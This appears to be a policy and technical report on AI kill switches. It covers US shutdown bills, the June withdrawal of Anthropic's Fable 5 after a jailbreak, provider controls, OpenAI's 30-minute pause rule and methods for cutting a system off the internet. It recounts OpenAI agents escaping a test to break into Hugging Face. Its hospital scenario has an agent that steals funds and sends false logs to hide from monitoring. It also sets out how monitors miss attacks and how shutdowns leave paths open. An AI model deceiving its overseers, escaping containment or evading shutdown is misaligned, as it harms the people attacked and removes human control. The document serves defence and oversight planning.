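Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company taking in $50 billion a year would lose about a seventh of its daily revenue, which it could afford for a while. The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

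None of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption could matter a great deal, because the best-known AI escape so far, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, happened during a cybersecurity test. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left their test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could reasonably argue that the escape was exempt.

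### The other proposals

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the developer decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy tried to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause delay. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would support the bill in an ordinary vote.

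The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns a different switch, one held by the owner of the network where an agent is operating. An employee may start an agent, or an outside company's software may contain one, without the organisation knowing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding such agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that NIST would have a year to do this. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Gottheimer's office, 2026) says federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

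A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, including systems able to subvert shutdown commands, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies.

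California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, but placing a new duty on private companies would normally require a law.

| Proposal | Who would operate the switch | What the government would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of large commercial models | Require the switch and, in an emergency, order its use | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
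| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced models | Require the switch | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations with agents on their networks | Write standards and apply them to agencies and contractors | Introduced in the House on 9 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; the bill bans the systems | Enforce the ban and oversee the destruction of banned systems | Introduced on 3 September |
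| California's executive order | Not yet settled | Advance the creation of a switch | Issued on 18 September |

In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to advance. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues were still describing kill-switch requirements as proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

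### Who should hold the power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a government kill switch over any information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". People use AI models to write, search and argue, so an order to shut one down could also restrict speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of concerns about speech and fears that central control would create a single point of failure.

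The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against abuse, since an order must be proportionate, the Secretary must report it to Congress, and a court can review it. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders. The first appeal goes to the Secretary who issued the order, and a model could be offline for weeks before a court ruled. Making orders expire automatically after a few days, unless a judge extended them, would meet much of Thierer's objection without slowing the first response.

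Even without the bill, the government would have some power to restrict AI models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If officials have no law designed for emergencies, they may stretch a law written for another purpose.

Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. He supports this with an analogy to American drone regulation, which he says held back the industry, rather than with evidence about AI companies. The bill does give some reason for concern, because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not mention regular drills, and the audits it describes happen only after an emergency order. A company could satisfy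 an inspector on paper with a switch it had never tested on a busy system.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer about who would use it than about when. The Act sets definite thresholds for deaths and damage, which would be reached only after a disaster. Its other triggers could apply much earlier but are vague. One of them, concealing an action from monitoring, would cover both a model that left an embarrassing mistake out of a log and one that hid a plan to copy itself. The Secretary would have to decide which of these cases deserved an emergency order, with only the word "proportionate" as a guide.

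Kennedy's approach gives that discretion to companies instead of the government, but companies lose money whenever they switch off a popular model. They do know their own systems best, and can act without a legal ruling. Yet OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, even though they had full control of the machines and needed no one's permission to stop it. A power to compel companies would not have helped there, because nobody in government knew there was anything to order. Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, makes the same point about the AI Kill Switch Act, calling detection "the real bottleneck". He adds that criminals can run open or foreign models that no US order can reach.

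Supporters reply that the models companies do control are already causing trouble. Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass his bill this year because advanced closed-weight models were carrying out unauthorised hacks (Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Developers can shut those models off. That open-weight models would escape is a reason to add other measures, but a poor reason to exempt closed ones.

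Supporters also deny that such laws would end innovation. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office, argues that companies could keep developing useful products but would be accountable for them. Rand Paul worried that a requirement would be too broad, and asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair question about a general requirement for "advanced" AI. The thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill would exclude most small companies, but a hospital that relies on a covered model could still lose service if Homeland Security shut that model down.

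Thierer's concern about foreign competition is harder to dismiss, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers serving customers elsewhere. Lawler shares this concern and concludes that the United States should improve its controls without slowing down. He says in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that a pause on building data centres "does not invent a kill switch" and would not identify the agents already on a hospital's network.

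The draft text of the AI Kill Switch Act is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Reason reports a concern that the bill was a hasty reaction to that one incident, but the date suggests otherwise. The leading companies have also accepted part of the argument for government intervention. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* quotes a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the idea of a government mechanism for slowing the industry down.

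Colgan and colleagues object instead that the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. They illustrate the problem with a scenario.

### An agent that attacks hospitals from rented servers

In the scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cybersecurity work. It runs the resulting agent on rented servers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins taking money from them and disguising it as consulting fees. It keeps creating new credentials for itself and sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

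**Where is the attack coming from?** Investigators cannot rely on the company's logs, but they can use records that the agent did not write. Hospitals keep their own records of log-ins and the network addresses they came from. The payments lead to an account. If the addresses belong to the data centre, its operator can look up which customer was using them, and the customer can confirm which model it was running. One hospital might see only an odd log-in and an unfamiliar invoice, so several hospitals would probably have to compare records before anyone recognised a pattern.

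**What is the least disruptive action that would stop it?** Each available action has a different reach.

| Action | Would it stop this agent? | Who else would it affect? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals cancel the credentials they know the agent is using | Only partly, because it has others | Few people, if hospitals identify the right accounts |
| The model's developer shuts down its public service | No, because this copy runs elsewhere | Everyone who uses the service |
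| The company stops its agent | Yes, if its controls still work | The company and its clients |
| The data centre switches off or unplugs the rented servers | Yes, unless there are copies elsewhere | The same company and its clients |
| Network companies disconnect the whole data centre | Yes, if they find every connection | All the data centre's customers |
| The utility disconnects the building | Perhaps, once any backup power runs out | All the data centre's customers, and possibly neighbours |

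The hospitals should cancel what they can immediately, and someone should call the company, which may cooperate once it sees evidence from outside its own systems. But the agent has already deceived its owner, and a "stop" command might pass through software that the agent has tampered with. Unplugging the rented servers by hand avoids that risk and affects only the company and its clients, so it is probably the best choice even if the company says it has already stopped the agent.

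The data-centre operator controls that action and might take it voluntarily under the terms of its contract, especially if hospitals and police both asked. If it refused, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

The AI Kill Switch Act would help little here. The incident would probably qualify, because the agent has concealed its actions from monitoring by sending false logs. But the mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million from the model, and the data-centre operator only rents out the servers, so neither would be a covered company. The developer probably would be, so Homeland Security could send it a valid order, but the developer has no control over this copy and could not carry the order out. Regulators might try to solve this by making developers keep a remote off switch in every copy they license, although the bill does not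 clearly require it.

A hospital that followed the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards would keep a current list of the agents on its network and could cut off any it did not recognise, without knowing where the servers were or waiting for a judge. This would protect the hospitals that had adopted the standards, but the agent would go on attacking others.

Confirming that the servers are off proves only that one copy of the agent has stopped. The data centre should keep the disks, which may list the credentials the agent created, because hospitals need to cancel every one. Hospitals should then watch for further log-ins from those accounts and for new accounts that behave in the same way. If the activity continues from other addresses, the agent has another copy or someone else has its credentials. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set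 itself up on new machines faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. Unplugging its servers would be unlikely to work either.

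## Shutting off a hosted system through its provider

If the agent in the hospital scenario had been running on its developer's service, the developer could have stopped it directly. Every request to a hosted system passes through a gateway that the provider controls, so the provider can block one user or all of them without knowing where they are.

### What a provider can do

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could respond to a danger it discovers after releasing a model. The developer could, for example, block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, disable a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. In practice, a provider can take roughly six actions, listed here from narrow to broad.

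| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| End a session | One conversation or task | The user's other sessions, and any program the agent has already started elsewhere |
| Revoke a key | Every program that uses the key | Programs using other keys, including keys the agent has made for itself |
| Close an account | All the account's keys and sessions | The same person's other accounts, including those with resellers |
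| Slow or restrict a model | Heavy use, or one kind of task | Everything else the model does |
| Withdraw a model | All public use of that model | The provider's other models, and copies outside its control |
| Stop the machines | Everything running on them | Machines elsewhere, and the weights on the disks |

Software can end a session without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews customers' agents, stops a conversation when it identifies a possible problem, and in some cases can recognise and block attempts to continue it. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may do harm before the system stops it. Salesforce sells a similar control, Agent Kill Switch, to companies that run agents. Axios reports that an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that the product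 then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This matters because a password stolen during a session still works after the session ends.

Slowing a model gives its provider more time to stop an attack. An attack that needs 10,000 requests takes ten hours at 1,000 requests an hour, but more than eight days at 50 an hour. An attacker with 20 accounts could still send 1,000 requests an hour, so limits on each account work best when the provider also checks who its customers are.

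In an invented example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the hourly usage limit on its model, and users discover that agents built on it can now work without interruption. Some of these agents run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. A company without such a list would have to either slow down an ambulance service or leave the attackers' use unrestricted.

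Withdrawing a model may not stop a particular agent, because its owner can connect it to another model, and some routing software does this automatically. Stopping the machines is more thorough but interrupts everything else running on them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial shutdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume, and many were still waiting in mid-August.

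### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The clearest real case of a provider withdrawing a model came in June 2026 and required none of the shutdown laws now before Congress. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, mainly for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

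Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the government. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come from that account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and a status notice by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

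| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
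| About 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before the ultimatum, the government had given no sign that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm with both models still online. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties and took effect in less than five hours.

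### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

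A network address can suggest which country a user is in, and a payment card usually shows where the bank is, but neither shows whether someone in Chicago is a Canadian citizen. Even a passport check on every direct subscriber would have missed the employees and clients of business customers, whose requests reach Anthropic only through those customers' own software.

Anthropic could cut off or restore access for particular organisations when the government named them. According to Herrera and Nolan, some weeks earlier officials had asked it to cut off one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it had quickly done so. For the partial return on 26 June, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government's letter exempted named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's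 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos.

An order can therefore be only as narrow as the provider's records allow. Officials who want to limit a shutdown should ask how the provider can already separate users, such as by account, organisation or billing country, and write the order in those terms. A location-based order might have kept Fable 5 available in the United States, although a determined foreign user could have used an American account.

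### The disagreement over the jailbreak

The government argued that the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. David Sacks, an administration adviser, accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

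Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, that the jailbreak was narrow, and that no provider could currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, companies could hardly release new models. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

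Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

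This is good evidence against the claim that Amazon's finding was dangerous, but weaker evidence against the official's broader worry about what Fable 5 could do if someone found a much better jailbreak. Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them, so a small flaw in those safeguards is more worrying than the same flaw in a weaker model's. But the government allowed Fable 5 back after 18 days, although Anthropic still held that no model could be fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the broader worry justified the shutdown, it is hard to see why one improved safeguard was enough to end it.

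### Resellers, customers and allied governments

Many customers did not get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic. AWS (2026) had offered it through Amazon's own Bedrock service and through a platform that Anthropic operated. Google Cloud and Microsoft also sold access. For Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access, so the shutdown required its resellers' cooperation as well as its own decision. AWS advertised "regional data residency", which lets customers keep their data in a chosen part of the world, but this did not protect them from a shutdown that covered every region.

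Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so most customers could switch to a less capable model. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, still sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. Spencer Fane notes that a contract may not provide for an 18-day suspension if it only gives customers a credit for brief outages and a right to cancel after long ones.

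Foreign governments had even less influence. According to The Next Web (2026), European organisations with access to Mythos lost it without notice, and the UK government asked for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance". CXM (2026) reports that Alistair Carns, a British MP, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model that a foreign government had just switched off. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that many close allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in their cybersecurity. The order was intended to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took a defensive tool away from these allies.

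A European Commission spokesperson responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, a French AI developer. But a replacement would also need large data centres and the power generation to run them, which Europe lacks, according to The Decoder. Moving to another American provider would leave a customer subject to the same government. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would protect the customer from this kind of order, probably with some loss of quality.

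Rasser warns that sudden shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Eighteen days is too short to test this forecast. If he is right, each shutdown would reduce the number of users the next one could affect.

### The terms of restoration

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic added a *classifier*, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming work than before. The dispute ended with a restriction on one capability, a much narrower action than withdrawing the model.

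If 99% of attempts are blocked and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The provider should also be able to notice a hundred similar attempts from one account, and could then close the account.

In its letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing, along with computing power and staff for joint research.

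Spencer Fane points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers got no protection, so a business that depends on Fable 5 still has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

Rasser would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a fix and closer monitoring, a more serious one could lead to limited access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. A provider already has the controls for each of these, but in June there was no agreed way to decide which remedy the evidence justified.

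### Why the order worked

The government sent one letter to one company, and within hours people around the world could no longer use a system that ran on several companies' clouds. The government did not need to locate any data centres, which is the main advantage of acting through a provider. This approach depended on two conditions that will not always hold.

Anthropic complied with the order, although it disputed the facts and several lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second had never before been used against every foreigner in the world. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard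 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt receives an answer but never the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to claim that the provider has released its technology.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. A company willing to risk penalties could have stayed online while asking a court to block the order. Anthropic had strong reasons not to, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court. A provider outside the reach of US law would have risked far less by staying online.

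The weights had also stayed on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Customers had received only the model's answers, so once the gateways blocked their requests, they had no copy of the model to run. If Anthropic had published the weights, or if someone had stolen them, the same letter would have stopped only the official service. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

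The order did not destroy Fable 5. Anthropic kept the weights, which is why the model could return a day after the controls ended.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Anthropic had to respond to a deadline set by someone else. OpenAI has tried to settle in advance when its own staff must stop a model. It adopted the procedure after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI describes how it works:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
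2. The investigators examine what the agent did and any reasoning they can read, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern.
3. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

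At those targets, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. It covers training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and all work the Astra models do with tools.

When people are unsure, the rule stops an activity unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. Without the rule, the activity would continue until somebody made a case for stopping it, which a busy team might never do. But the rule cannot protect against people who are confident and wrong. The staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June had a reasonable explanation for what they saw, and a team today could reach the same conclusion within 30 minutes.

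The response period also starts only if the monitoring detects something. Axios describes Anthropic's tests of a comparable system, in which the monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. These results are for Anthropic's system and an earlier model, but they show why a provider should not treat the absence of alerts as proof of safety.

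*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. This would remove the delay, which could matter a great deal against an agent that works faster than people, but it would also make false alarms more disruptive. Pausing an internal test by mistake wastes some research time, while automatically withdrawing a popular model could interrupt work at thousands of companies. Automatic shutdown therefore makes most sense at first for internal tests and single sessions, with a person still deciding whether to withdraw a public model.

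### Signs that a shutdown has failed

A provider can test a shutdown from outside by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts, through every reseller and in every region. Any response from the suspended model means a route is still open. In June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to run similar checks on their own systems, looking for alternative names for the models, automatic fallback settings and outside platforms that might still be passing requests to the models.

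If the harmful activity continues, investigators can compare its timing with the provider's logs. If a hospital records a suspicious log-in at 3:10 and the logs contain a matching request from the same minute, the model is probably still running on the provider's machines, and someone is using a key or account that the provider has not blocked. The provider should trace and revoke that credential, then look for others created by the same user. If new ones keep appearing, it may have to withdraw the whole model.

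If the logs contain no matching request and nobody has tampered with them, the activity is probably coming from somewhere else. The source could be an ordinary program that the agent left behind, a different model, or a copy of the same model on other machines. A simple program usually repeats the same steps, while an agent is more likely to change its approach when defenders block it. Investigators should also look for large unexplained transfers out of the provider's systems, which would make it more likely that someone has copied the weights. Revoking more keys will not stop a copy that never contacts the provider, so someone will have to find the machines it runs on or cut their internet connection.

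## Disconnecting a system from the internet

A copy of a model that never contacts its developer may still need the internet to reach its targets, receive instructions or move to other machines. People who have no control over the software can cut that connection at several points.

### How traffic finds its way

Every machine on the internet communicates through a numerical *address*, and the DNS directory matches names such as example.org to these addresses. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the directory, and 12 organisations run nearly 2,000 copies of them around the world. Most lookups don't reach a root server, because internet providers keep recent answers in a local store, or *cache*.

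An address identifies a destination but not the route to it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks belonging to internet providers, cloud companies, universities and other organisations. Under the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers choose a path from the announcements they receive. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks soon have no path to its machines.

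Internet traffic runs over physical links. Many networks connect through shared equipment in buildings called *internet exchange points*, while others use private lines. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, according to the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Undersea cables carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents.

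| What to cut | Who can cut it | How fast | Who else loses service | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine's cable | Data-centre operator | Minutes, once someone is at the machine | That machine's users | A second connection, including a wireless one |
| Traffic to one address | Internet providers and long-distance carriers | Minutes for each company | Anyone sharing the address | Traffic through companies that have not blocked it |
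| A domain name | The company that registered the name, or the operator of its ending, such as .org | Up to a day or two, as caches expire | Every service under that name | Anyone who has the numerical address |
| A network's route announcements | The network, or the carriers that pass its announcements on | Minutes | All the network's customers | Private lines, or a carrier that still announces the route |
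| Exchange points and cables | Their operators, or a government using force | Hours to days | Whole cities or regions | Traffic that can take another path |

A carrier can also stop traffic by continuing to announce the route but discarding whatever arrives. Anyone who checks only the route announcements will think that the route still works.

### Closing every path out of one building

A large data centre usually has several outside connections, and an agent needs only one to stay online. Fibre lines from different carriers usually enter the building at different points, so that damage to one line cannot take the whole site offline. The data centre may also have private lines to the company's other sites, and a mobile connection that engineers use for repairs when the main network fails. Tenants in a shared building may have ordered their own lines or satellite terminals.

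A system can stay online if a shutdown misses just one of its paths to the internet, as happened in Iran's national shutdown in spring 2026. The government blocked traffic at the country's international gateway, but part of the video company SabaIdea stayed reachable. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that five of the company's 15 address blocks reached the global internet through a British content-delivery network, without passing through the gateway. The government could not have blocked those five without disrupting that network's other customers.

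The danger of leaving one link connected depends on what the system would use it for. Copying the 167-gigabyte version of DeepSeek-V4 takes a little over two minutes on a fibre line that carries 10 gigabits per second, but more than seven hours over a mobile connection that uploads at 50 megabits per second. A thousand words of instructions, about six kilobytes, would pass over the same mobile connection in about a millisecond. Cutting the fast lines first therefore helps a lot if officials mainly fear that someone will steal the weights, but very little if they fear that an agent is directing programs elsewhere, because it could keep sending instructions until the last link is cut.

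Disconnecting a system requires a complete list of its links to the internet, and the data-centre operator's records may omit links that tenants have installed. Carriers' bills and a walk around the building, including the roof, can reveal some of these. Staff should then unplug the cables by hand, so that the system cannot use software to reconnect itself. For wireless links, a mobile operator can suspend a SIM card and a satellite company can deactivate a terminal, so the list of emergency contacts should include both companies.

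Governments have some experience of cutting satellite links. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital-rights group Access Now, recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. Methods of disconnecting people in conflicts included jamming signals and seizing terminals, which are much easier to search for in one building than across a country.

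### What happens when a country disconnects

Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since they began counting in 2016. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. The count includes regional cuts and blocks on single platforms. Only a few countries lost internet access nationwide, and outside companies measured the effects closely.

| Shutdown | Length | Measured loss | What stayed connected |
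|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, from 29 September 2025 | About 48 hours | Connectivity fell to 1% of normal | A trickle of traffic |
| Tanzania, from 29 October 2025 | About 26 hours | Traffic fell by more than 90% | Less than a tenth of normal traffic |
| Iran, from 8 January 2026 | 17 days | Machines visible from abroad fell by 98% | Very little at first; domestic services began returning after ten days |
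| Iran, from 1 March 2026 | 86 days | Machines visible from abroad fell by about 99% | Domestic services, and approved users' access to the global internet |

Afghanistan's Taliban government ordered an internet shutdown to "prevent immorality". *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”* (Madory, 2025) dates the start to 5:08 pm local time. As Afghan networks withdrew their routes, the number of address blocks they announced fell from 604 to 197 in the first 20 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025). Cloudflare reports that Tanzania's shutdown came during violent protests on election day.

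In Iran, domestic internet providers depend on a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, for their connections abroad, so the government can cut off many networks from one place. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) records, from Cloudflare's data, that traffic fell by nearly 90% between 8:00 and 8:30 pm local time during protests on 8 January and was effectively zero by 10:15. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that state, commercial and mobile networks all lost between 94% and 99% of their visible machines. These losses are much easier to explain by one central action than by separate decisions at each company.

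A government without such a gateway would have to persuade or compel many companies. When Uganda's regulator ordered a shutdown before the January 2026 election, it sent instructions to the mobile operators, according to Cloudflare. The United States has far more networks and international links than Uganda or Iran, so a national shutdown there would probably be slower and less complete.

The January shutdown in Iran also probably went further than its planners intended. It took down the National Information Network, a domestic network built to keep working when the country is cut off from the global internet, and disconnected SIM cards that were supposed to keep their access. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites a report that the government had rushed (*A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, 2026). Domestic services had kept running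 when Iran cut about 90% of its international traffic in June 2025, according to Filterwatch (2025). They also worked during the long shutdown that followed the US and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026, although users complained of poor service and heavy censorship.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that senior officials had SIM cards with access to the global internet, and that the government, under pressure, extended these to some professions. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day and the indirect losses at about twice that. Over 86 days, the two add up to roughly $8 billion to $10 billion. This is one businessman's estimate, and it is difficult to separate the shutdown's cost from that of the war and a US blockade. But about 10 million Iranians have jobs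 that depend on being online, so the losses were certainly large.

Afghanistan's shutdown was much shorter but still halted flights by the airline Kam Air for two days and disrupted banking and aid work, according to Castanet's *The Taliban government in Afghanistan rejects reports of a nationwide internet ban*. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025) adds that people lost access to healthcare and education.

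### Checking that the cut is complete

Investigators can look for a disconnection from outside with IODA, which checks whether networks are still announcing routes, whether machines respond when it contacts them, and whether the network is still sending the stray traffic that connected machines constantly produce. Routes and responses disappeared together in Afghanistan but not in Iran, where anyone who relied on only one measurement could have been badly wrong.

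Iran's gateway discarded traffic but left most routes in place. Throughout both shutdowns in 2026, 80% to 88% of the country's address blocks still appeared in the global routing system, about the same as on a normal day. Monitoring tools that tracked only routes therefore showed Iran as online when almost nobody there could use the internet.

Counting the machines that answered was misleading in the opposite direction. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian machines visible to an internet-scanning company rose to about 3.6 times its previous level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked the count by contacting every address in 20 blocks, and got answers even from addresses that no machine can have. Equipment at Iran's gateway was replying automatically for about three million machines that did not exist.

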